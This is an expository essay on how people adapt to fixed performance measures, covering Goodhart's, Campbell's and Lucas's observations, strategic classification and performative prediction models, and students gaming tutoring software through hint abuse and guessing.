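# How students, users and military opponents adapt to fixed performance measures and make them fail

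## What a fixed performance measure is and how people's responses break it

A performance measure is a quantity that someone chooses in advance and then uses to judge success or to train a system. It stands in for the designer's goal. The designer of a mathematics tutoring program wants pupils to learn fractions, and may count the problems they answer correctly. A shop that wants its automated assistant to solve customers' real problems may count the complaints that end with a satisfied customer. An air force that wants to weaken an enemy army may count the wrecked tanks in its photographs.

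Each of these numbers can look sound when the designer picks it but go wrong once pupils, customers or opponents notice how it works. Some pupils find that the program displays the answer if they ask for enough hints, and they copy it. Some customers find that reporting a broken parcel brings an immediate refund, even if nothing broke. The enemy army parks plywood tanks in a field as decoys. These are all cases of strategic adaptation, in which people change their behaviour because of how someone measures them or how a system responds to them.

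Adaptation is often welcome. Teachers set tests partly so that students will revise, and a student who revises for a test is adapting to a measure just as much as one who copies. Gaming is the narrower case in which people raise a score, or get a system's rewards, without serving the goal. Both students raise their scores, but only the one who revises learns more, and a designer who sees only the scores cannot tell which student that is.

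Many tasks have dependable fixed measures. A steel beam carries the same load whether or not an engineer is testing it. Chess has a dependable measure even though each player studies the other and responds, because checkmate is the goal itself and both players can see the board. Tutoring, customer service and war have no such measure. Learning happens in a student's head, and its value may show only months later. A shop sees what customers report, which may differ from what happened to the parcel, and an army at war hides its condition on purpose. Designers therefore count something easier to observe, and the people whose behaviour produces the count have their own reasons to change it.

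In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes the "standard model" of artificial intelligence, in which people define a fixed objective and a machine works out how to achieve it. He considers this a mistake. The approach suits artificial settings such as a simulated Go board, where designers can specify completely what they want. He argues that they have very little chance of doing so in the wider world, and that a more capable machine will pursue a wrong objective more effectively. He would rather build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it, an idea he formalises as assistance games. Russell's complaint is mainly about objectives that were incomplete when the designer wrote them. Adaptation is a further problem, because a measure can agree well with the goal in every trial beforehand and stop matching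 it later, when people have had time to learn the measure.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Three scholars described versions of this problem in the mid-1970s. Later writers often conflate their claims, which differ on what fails and why.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper called *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984). Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the definition of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of the breakdowns, but they seemed worst in the quantities that central banks had targeted. Goodhart concluded that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when the authorities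 try to use it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024).

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more heavily people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. He had presented a version of this argument in Hungary in May 1974. As an example, he compared voting figures with census figures in Chicago. People trusted the census more, although it had few safeguards and the vote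 had elaborate ones. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, whereas politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

Another of Campbell's cases resembles modern tutoring software. In Texarkana, outside contractors brought teaching machines and individualised lessons into schools, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a better score on that test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the Texarkana case shows both parts of his claim, since the scores lost their value as evidence and the lessons got worse.

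The American economist Robert Lucas had a different target. Economists were using models that they had fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that the equations in such models describe how people make decisions, and that people decide partly in the light of the policy they expect. A new policy therefore changes the equations. His example of inflation shows how. A seller who sees the price of his own goods rise cannot tell at once whether demand for them has grown or whether all prices are going up, so he produces somewhat more. Across the whole economy, in a simple version of the model, this gives

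output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where k is a positive number. Suppose that inflation has averaged 2% for many years. Output is high in the years when inflation happens to reach 4% and low when it falls to 1%, and an economist who plots the figures finds what looks like a reliable trade-off. A government then decides to hold inflation at 4% for good. Sellers come to expect 4%, the difference in the brackets falls to zero, and the extra output disappears. In Lucas's model k also shrinks when the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers then read less into a rise in their own price.

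The sellers in this example make sensible use of what they know without cheating, whereas the people in Campbell's cases manipulate a number to protect their pay or careers. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, makes a similar distinction between Campbell, who studied how participants exploit a measure, and Goodhart, who noticed that an inference about a system fails when the rules change. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart regards his observation as somewhat broader than Lucas's because the authorities adapt too. Once they have announced a target, they want to claim success and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so. Lucas concluded that economists have some hope of forecasting how people will respond to a rule if the government announces it and people understand it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, have since built a formal model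 in which people alter, at a known cost, the data that a prediction relies on.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

By the 2010s, "Goodhart's law" referred to several distinct mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four variants. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scorers also selects for luck. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the designer's intervention breaks the relationship, as when a company plans a wind farm from wind-speed records and then builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. In the adversarial variant, people whose goals differ from the designer's break the relationship.

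Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to respond to the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The team will be disappointed even if no player knows about the policy. Some of the trouble with monetary targets may also have been regressional, since a central bank that picks the relationship with the best past record will tend to pick one whose record was partly luck.

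Not every imperfect measure fails badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the discrepancy, and study whether M and G remain correlated among the highest values of M. When both the goal and the discrepancy follow a normal distribution, very large discrepancies are rare, and the correlation weakens so slowly that the measure stays useful under quite strong selection. When the discrepancy has a thicker tail than the goal, extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal. The correlation at the top can then turn negative, so that pushing M higher does harm. They suggest that in thick-tailed cases, even an overall correlation of 0.99 may not justify selecting fewer than about the top 14%. Most of their results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which seems doubtful once people adapt, because those who cannot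 earn a high score honestly have the most reason to inflate theirs.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial variant by whether the designer offers people an incentive. Without an incentive, a person who knows in advance how the designer will make choices can still exploit them. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends the products with the highest ratings, and a product's rating equals its quality plus X, where X is everything else that affects ratings, such as attractive packaging, and averages zero. A seller who wants high profit margins decides what to offer by multiplying each product's margin by its X. Across the whole catalogue, this score doesn't indicate margin, because X is negative as often as it is positive. But the assistant recommends only products with high ratings, and X is mostly positive among those, so the ones that score well on the seller's rule tend to be profitable.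 The recommendations fill up with well-packaged, profitable goods, and a high rating becomes a poorer sign of quality, even though the seller hasn't changed any ratings.

When the designer does offer an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Such a reward gives people a reason to raise the measure, in addition to whatever they already wanted. They then look for anything that raises it, including causes the designer had assumed were constant or had not considered, such as cobra breeding. People can also produce the effect merely by choosing which cases to handle. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs.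 The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

How far people go in adapting to a measure depends on what they want. A pupil who copies an answer usually doesn't object to learning fractions, but copying is less work. An enemy army wants the attacker's goal to fail and will sacrifice a good deal to stop it.

### Three routes to failure

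The four variants classify failures by their statistics and by who causes them. What a system does, the effect it has and the evidence of that effect form a chain, and a designer also needs to know where that chain has broken. People can break it in three ways.

People can falsify the evidence that a measure relies on. Plywood tanks and invented refund claims are examples, and Campbell cites another from research on American police departments. Officials judged departments by the share of crimes they solved, and a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. These confessions improved the figures without the police catching anyone new. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists a related failure, "input spoofing", among the ways that systems with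 several parties go wrong.

People can also shift their effort towards whatever the designer counts. The evidence is then accurate, so inspecting it more closely will not help. A Soviet nail factory did best by making its largest nails when planners judged output by weight, and its smallest when they judged it by the number of items. The nails were real in both cases, but often not the ones people needed. In Manheim's classroom example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students will then probably ask many questions that get in the way of learning.

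The last way to break a measure is to change the world so that the measured action no longer has its effect. An air force destroys a bridge, photographs correctly show that the bridge is down, and the enemy keeps moving supplies by ferry. Nobody has faked a result or neglected a duty, but destroying the bridge no longer stops the supplies. Lucas's sellers do something similar without any hostile intent. The government delivers its 4% inflation, but the extra output that used to come with it does not appear.

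Some cases fall between shifting effort and falsifying evidence. The contractors in Texarkana taught pupils the answers to particular test questions, so the scores accurately reflected what pupils knew about those questions but gave a false picture of their general achievement. Which of the two the contractors did depends on what the schools took the test to show.

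## The mathematics of a rule that people respond to

A designer who can foresee how people will respond to a rule can allow for the response when writing it. Computer scientists and economists have used models to work out how. In these models, the designer announces a rule, people spend effort or money adjusting to it, and the designer's success depends on how well the rule works afterwards. The models give exact answers in simple cases. They also show what a designer would need to know about people to get those answers right, and what happens when the designer guesses badly.

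### Strategic classification

The number of books in a family's home predicts fairly well how a child will do at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who learned of the rule could buy books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) used this example in *Strategic Classification* to introduce what is now the standard model of a decision rule that people can game.

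In their model the designer moves first, by publishing a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Each person knows the rule and can change their data from x to y before applying, at a cost c(x, y). They choose the y that maximises

reward for the decision at y − c(x, y).

Anyone the rule would already accept leaves their data alone. Everyone else makes the easiest change that gets them accepted, or does nothing if the burden of that change outweighs the benefit of acceptance. The designer then applies the rule to the changed data, and does well if the decisions match those that people's original data justified.

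Suppose a school wants to pass students who know at least 60% of a course. Students' knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the test measures it accurately as long as nobody cheats. Students can fake extra points, for instance by buying leaked answers. Each point costs 1, and a pass is worth 15. If the school sets the pass mark at 60, students who know between 45% and 60% will find it worthwhile to fake the difference. Out of every 100 students, 55 now pass, but 15 of them, more than a quarter, know too little. The same test with the same pass mark would have made no mistakes before students knew about it.

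The school can restore accuracy by raising the pass mark to 75. Students will still fake up to 15 points, so those who know 60 or more will pass and the rest will give up. The test scores remain inflated, but the decisions are all correct. To find the right mark, the school has to know how hard it is to fake points and how much students value a pass.

The calculation gets harder with more complicated data. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs they call separable, where the cost of a change is the price of the new data minus the price of the old. Books fit this pattern, since going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 cost. Given enough examples, the method comes as close as the designer likes to the best possible accuracy. They also proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. This means no method can do it quickly in every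 case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no method can always quickly find even a locally optimal rule, which is roughly one that small changes do not improve. Both results concern the worst case, so they matter little to a school with one test and one mark, but more to a lender that weighs dozens of facts about each applicant.

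Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what spammers would lose by changing their messages. For example, a message meant to spread malware is useless to the spammer without its link. Their classifier beat a standard one even when they assumed only a little gaming and their estimates of these losses were partly wrong. However, the model generated the spammers' responses, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in the estimates, but it doesn't show whether real spammers behave this way.

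The model also counts every change as gaming. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) points out that some people respond by genuinely improving. If the students who know between 45 and 60 reached 60 by studying, all 55 passes would be genuine and the original mark of 60 would be right. A school that raised the mark to 75 because it believed those students were faking would be making a mistake.

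### What a stricter rule costs qualified people

A pass mark of 75 produces no wrong decisions, but it is unfair to some students. A student who knows 62% of the course deserves to pass and would have passed honestly under the old mark, but now she has to fake 13 points.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) named this cost the social burden and defined it as the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to be accepted under the rule. In the pass-mark example, it rises as follows.

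| Pass mark | Who passes | False passes per 100 students | Average cost to a qualified student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 and above | 15 | 0 |
| 65 | 50 and above | 10 | 0.3 |
| 70 | 55 and above | 5 | 1.3 |
| 75 | 60 and above | 0 | 2.8 |

Each step removes five false passes but adds more burden than the last, because a higher mark affects more qualified students and requires more of each one. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the naive one also imposes a greater burden. They argue that designers should usually choose something between the two extremes, and they criticise earlier research for considering only the institution's side. American borrowers who would repay their loans anyway already bear this kind of burden when they open unneeded credit lines to raise their credit scores.

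### When some people can game more easily than others

So far, faking a point has cost every student the same. Suppose instead that it costs half of them 3 per point, perhaps because they don't know anyone who sells answers. A pass is still worth 15, so these students will fake at most 5 points. With a pass mark of 75, they pass only if they know 70 or more, and those who know between 60 and 70 fail although they are qualified. This results in 5 wrong decisions for every 100 students.

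If the school lowers the mark to 65, it judges the students who pay 3 correctly, but those who pay 1 pass from 50 upwards, so 5 in every 100 students pass without knowing enough. Any mark between 65 and 75 produces the same total of five errors, and any mark outside that range produces more. Within the range, the school can only choose how the errors are divided between unqualified students who pay 1 and pass, and qualified students who pay 3 and fail. At a mark of 75, qualified students who pay 1 need to spend 2.8 on average, while those who pay 3 need to spend 8.4. Milli and colleagues proved that such gaps between groups widen as the institution makes its rule more accurate.

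The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied the same difficulty for decisions that come in degrees, such as the size of a scholarship. Each student has a natural score, which is what they would get if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability. The designer chooses how much weight to put on the score, and students inflate their scores more when it carries more weight:

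observed score = natural score + m × weight × gaming ability,

where m reflects how easy the score is to manipulate. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the designer could subtract the same amount from each score and recover the natural scores exactly. When abilities differ, a high score may come from a strong student or from a skilful gamer, and the designer cannot tell which.

The designer wants the award to match the natural score and measures failure by the average squared difference. In the simplest case m is 1, and natural scores and gaming abilities each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. If w is the weight, and the designer corrects for average inflation, the loss is

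(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The (1 − w)² term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences between students, and the w⁴ term is the loss from rewarding gaming. Frankel and Kartik compare several ways of choosing w.

| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1 |
| Trusts data from before the score mattered | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps updating the weight on new data until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
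| Allows for gaming in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, a designer who trusts the old data does no better than one who ignores the scores. A designer who keeps updating the weight does much better. This designer starts with a weight of 1, sees that scores have become less reliable and cuts the weight to 0.5, then finds that gaming has fallen and raises it to 0.8. After several more rounds the weight settles near 0.68, which is the best weight for the data the designer then has.

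A weight slightly below 0.68 is better still, because a small cut barely affects how well the designer uses the data but improves the data by giving students less reason to game. The designer then has to stick to the lower weight. Once the weight is 0.59, the weight that makes the best use of the cleaner data is 0.74, and a designer who switches to it brings the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition can make such restraint impossible, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that don't.

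Their advice assumes that gaming ability is worthless to the designer, but a student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses. If the designer values that ability enough, the advice can reverse. The same two economists found in *Muddled Information* (2019) that higher stakes make a score reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural score. Showing the score to more observers can therefore make it less useful to those who already relied on it. For example, a test may become less informative to one university when ten others adopt it.

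### Performative prediction

These models all start from individuals with costs and rewards. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, described only how the data as a whole change in response to a model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the designer uses the model. In the pass-mark example, θ is the mark, and D(θ) describes what students know and score when they face it.

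An ordinary evaluation collects one set of data and compares models on it. Perdomo and colleagues instead assess each model on the data that it brings about, and call the result the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ),

where the loss is a number that grows with the model's errors.

The definition covers more than gaming. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), mentions a navigation app that recommends the fastest road and thereby fills it with cars, although the drivers are not trying to manipulate anything. It also describes a system that some American school districts use to predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate. The schools help those pupils and more of them graduate, which makes the predictions wrong. Anyone who assessed the system only by its accuracy would therefore rate it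 lower, even though it had done its job.

#### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals a designer might have. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data would change nothing. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is assessed on the data it produces.

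The pass-mark school shows how they can differ. Suppose all students can again fake at 1 per point, and the school learns after each exam who really knew the material. Every year it adopts the whole-number mark that would have produced the fewest errors on the latest results. It begins with 60, and 15 students in every 100 fake their way to a score of exactly 60. A mark of 61 would have stopped them all while failing only one qualified student, so the school moves to 61. The next year's students fake one more point. The mark keeps rising until it reaches 67.

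Here too, 15 in every 100 students have faked a score of exactly 67, but by now seven of them are qualified and eight are not. These results suggest that a mark of 68 would remove the eight false passes but wrongly fail eight qualified students, the seven who faked and one whose honest score falls between 67 and 68. The school therefore sees no benefit in raising the mark and stays at 67, with eight false passes in every 100 students. A mark of 75 would eliminate false passes, but the school cannot tell from the results at 67 that the qualified students would fake a few more points to reach a higher mark.

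Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it, even when a much better model exists. A designer can check for stability by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes. Checking for optimality is much harder because it requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has tried.

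A model can also lower its performative risk by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 percentage points. A forecast of 75% is stable, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast under squared error is about 83%. That forecast is too high, since heads comes up only 77% of the time, but it pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A video site can raise its measured predictive accuracy either by learning what viewers like or by nudging them towards whatever it already predicts well.

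#### When retraining settles down

Many organisations deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on recent data. Whether this ever settles depends on how strongly people respond. Imagine a homework app that displays a forecast θ of how many problems a class will do that evening. The class takes the forecast partly as a target, and on average does

10 + 0.5θ

problems. Each day the app replaces its forecast with the previous evening's average. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. At 20 the forecast comes true after everyone has seen it. The distance to 20 halves each time because the response factor is 0.5.

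If the factor is 1.5, the forecasts run 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 and keep growing. Each increase in the forecast produces a larger increase in the result, so the gap between them widens with every retraining. If the factor is negative, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts heavy traffic, the forecasts swing above and below the stable value. The swings die out if the factor is between −1 and 0 and grow if it is below −1.

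Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this condition. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The shift is the average distance that the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss.
- γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

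If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best models for the two sets of data differ by at most εβd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, meaning ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model. For the homework app with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so retraining converges if the response factor is below 1 in absolute value.

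They also showed that each assumption matters. If the loss does not curve enough, retraining can fail to settle however weakly people respond. The school's count of wrong passes and fails has no such curve, because it jumps whenever a student crosses the mark, so the theorem does not guarantee that the school's retraining will settle. They also simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records, with an assumed formula for how borrowers would change three of ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change and failed to settle when they were easy to change.

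Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that a designer who also trains on data from earlier rounds can reach a stable model faster, and can sometimes reach one when ordinary retraining fails.

A stable model can still perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when people respond weakly and the loss function curves sharply, provided that small changes in the data have only a limited effect on the loss. Without that condition, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest performative risk, and an engineer watching the model's settings stop changing would have no sign that anything was wrong. Retraining converges to this worst model when people's sensitivity to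 the model is between half the limit for convergence and the limit itself.

### Whether people respond as the models assume

The pass-mark calculation assumes that students know the mark, work out exactly how far to raise their scores, and stop there. If they did, then with a pass mark of 60, nobody would score between 45 and 60, and many students would score exactly 60.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for this pattern in published data and mostly didn't find it. American lenders in 2003 commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best loans, yet the distribution of scores showed no jump at 620. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though an extra half star brings in customers. Scores on New York's high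 school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, but the teachers who graded the exams caused the jumps, which disappeared after reforms in 2012 left teachers much less opportunity to adjust scores.

People may be gaming a measure even when the data show no jump at the cutoff. Lenders used other information and different cutoffs, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, and a restaurant that buys fake reviews cannot control its final average precisely. The data are evidence against perfect gaming, which the New York teachers came close to because they knew the cutoff and could set the score themselves.

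A field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight gives more direct evidence. Participants used an app that imitated the ones lenders use to assess borrowers from their phones, and earned a reward if it predicted that they had a high income. Those who saw the exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who had only a vague idea of it often changed in the wrong direction.

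#### What goes wrong when the designer overestimates people

Suppose that only 40% of students are willing to fake, but the school assumes that all students are. It raises the mark from 60 to 75, and 9 in every 100 students fail although they are qualified and honest. If it had kept the mark at 60, 6 in every 100 would have passed without being qualified, so assuming that everyone would fake made its decisions worse. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a designer who expects perfect responses sets a mark at least as high as a designer who uses any other plausible account of how people respond, and imposes at least as great a social burden.

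Retraining is also fragile. If 10% of students are unwilling to fake at the school that updates its mark every year, the mark still climbs from 60 to 67. At 67, a few honest students who scored between 60 and 67 fail unfairly. The results show no fakers in that range, because all the fakers have moved up to 67, so lowering the mark to 60 seems to correct some errors without creating new ones. The school lowers it, the fakers then aim only for 60, and the climb begins again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that any share of people who never respond, however small, can rule out a stable mark in this way.

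Their own model assumes that each person aims at a slightly wrong version of the rule, with errors that average out across the population. People then no longer cluster at the mark, stable marks exist again, and the best mark is lower. The model fits the Kenyan results better than a model of perfect gaming does, at least for participants who saw the formula.

#### Mistakes that follow a pattern

People responding to a rule may misjudge it in similar ways, so their errors may not average out. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked volunteers to improve an applicant's chances under a rule whose weights they could see. The volunteers tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias grew when the rule had more features or more unequal weights. Some also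 put extra effort into whichever feature started lowest, even when the weights were similar.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes often help the designer, but not always. Qualified people make them too, and some miss the cutoff or wrongly decide that they can't reach it. If many do, while unqualified people overshoot and get in, the designer would be better off if everyone gamed the rule perfectly.

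Hiding the rule is a common way to make gaming harder, and it has similar drawbacks. Hardt and colleagues warned that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues studied systems that must treat groups of applicants equally by some standard, such as accepting the same share of each group. In their model, keeping the standard secret leads applicants in every group to waste effort on the wrong changes, and fewer qualified people get in. Publishing it lets applicants with more resources exploit it. They propose publishing a list of possible standards and letting applicants work out the real one from repeated decisions. In their simulations, this did better than either keeping the standard secret or publishing it. Podimata notes that people seldom know a rule fully, and that researchers have not agreed on how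 to model partial knowledge.

#### Advice from language models

People who cannot work out a good response can now ask a language model for one. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated this with 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) advised each person on where to put their effort, without seeing the decision rule. Xie and colleagues compared the results with those of simulated people who responded as the theory predicts.

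In hiring, GPT-5's advice raised the average score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the theoretical response. In law school admissions, both raised it by about 0.08. The advice was also more varied. In hiring, the theoretical response put nearly all the effort into computer skills, while GPT-5's advice divided it between computer skills and education. But for loans, the theoretical response raised scores by 0.095, while advice from the three models raised them by no more than 0.010, perhaps because that setting had the most features to choose between.

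Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory remains a reasonable guide to the average behaviour of people who take such advice. If so, the assumption that people game rules skilfully, which fitted the Kenyan participants poorly, may become more realistic as more people consult language models, particularly since newer models are better than those in the study. However, the simulated people did exactly what the models told them. Real applicants may ignore the advice, follow only part of it or find it too expensive, and a designer needs to know how many will do so to set the right mark.

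## How students game tutoring software that gives hints and tracks mastery

An intelligent tutoring system sets problems, gives hints and feedback, and estimates which skills a student has learned. A student using one meets the same rules hundreds of times a term and sees the result of each action within seconds. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of students exploiting such software to 1973, when they worked at teletype terminals. Some researchers called the habit "sleazing", a high-school student's word, until Baker held a contest for a better name and "gaming the system" won.

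Most of the evidence comes from two American systems, which Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) describe in *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*. Cognitive Tutors, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, break each mathematics problem into steps and check every step. ASSISTments, an online homework system, shows the whole problem first and breaks it down only if the student has trouble. Both flag errors immediately, and both offer a series of hints that ends with the answer.

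### Two ways to get an answer without working it out

Students who abuse hints use the help button to get answers. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes three levels of help in the Cognitive Tutors. If a student has to solve 2x = 12, the first hint might tell her to get x by itself and the second to divide both sides by the same number. The third tells her to divide both sides by 2. A student who wants to learn can stop at the first hint that helps and try the step, but one who just wants to finish clicks through all three in a few seconds, reads only the last and copies it.

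Some students exploit the tutor's feedback by guessing systematically. The tutor marks each attempt immediately and allows unlimited attempts, so a student can type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepts a number, or click each box in turn on a multiple-choice question.

With either tactic, the student enters the correct answer and the tutor lets her move to the next problem. The count of completed problems is therefore accurate, but it no longer indicates learning. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues distinguish this from cheating because the student exploits loopholes without breaking any rule. They compare it to the widely accepted tricks that test-preparation companies teach for guessing answers on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

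### How a tutor estimates mastery

Many tutors don't rely on completion alone. They also keep a mastery estimate for each skill, a running probability that the student knows it. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, developed the standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, which the teaching guide *KT Learning Lab 1* describes as still the most widely used at scale. The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and never forgets it. It needs four numbers:

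- the prior, which is the probability that the student knows the skill before starting
- the slip rate s, which is the probability that a student who knows the skill makes a mistake anyway
- the guess rate g, which is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway
- the learning rate t, which is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up at any one attempt.

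Designers fit these numbers in advance to the records of a representative group of students. The tutor then updates its estimate, L, after each answer. It first works out how likely it is that the student already knew the skill:

after a correct answer, K = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

after an error, K = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

It then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

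new L = K + (1 − K)t.

A student who doesn't know a skill gets the correct answer from a classmate and types it in. The software's model gives the skill a prior of 0.3, a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The chance of a student knowing the skill and answering correctly is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance of not knowing it and guessing correctly is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The estimated probability that the student knows the skill therefore rises to 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. The model then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34 for learning, which brings the estimate to 0.69. Two more copied answers raise it to 0.98.

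| | Three borrowed correct answers | Three requests for a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After the first step | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| After the second step | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| After the third step | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The Cognitive Tutors that Corbett and colleagues describe treat a skill as mastered when the estimated probability that the student knows it reaches 0.95. A student who gets answers from a classmate can reach that threshold without learning the skill. The tutor calculates the estimate using a guess rate of 0.2, which describes a student guessing alone, but a student with a reliable classmate is right nearly every time. A language model or a friend who did the problem yesterday could provide the same help. The student can also see the method working, since the tutor shows a bar for each skill that fills as the estimate rises. The tutor gives no separate test before it decides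 that a student has mastered a skill.

Asking for a hint lowers the software's estimate that a student knows a skill. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, only the first attempt at each step counts, and tutors usually score a request for help as an error. In the example, one hint cuts the estimate from 0.30 to 0.05. The formula then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.95 for learning, which raises the estimate to 0.15. Corbett and colleagues apply the same learning rate after errors as after correct answers, so a student who copies the last hint without reading it gets as much credit for learning as one who studies it. If a student asks for a hint at every step, the estimate settles at about 0.11.

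Completion counts and mastery estimates fail in different ways. A student who copies answers from hints completes many problems, but her mastery estimate stays low, so a tutor that requires mastery keeps giving her more. A student who gets her first answers from outside the tutor raises both measures. The mastery estimate can also be too low, for example when a student asks for the full solution, studies it and learns the method.

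Requiring mastery doesn't stop a patient student either. Even from 0.11, three correct first attempts in a row raise the estimate to just over 0.95. A student with a one-in-five chance of guessing right would need 155 attempts on average to get three in a row. On a menu with two options she would need only 14, though she would need more if the designers had set a higher guess rate for that step. Baker and colleagues point out that a tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and that teachers sometimes move slow students on to the next lesson to keep them from falling too far behind.

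Designers could allow for borrowed answers by raising the guess rate. At 0.4, a student needs four correct answers in a row to pass instead of three. Students who borrow answers only need to borrow one more, but every honest student who already knows the skill also has to solve one more problem, much as a higher pass mark burdens qualified people.

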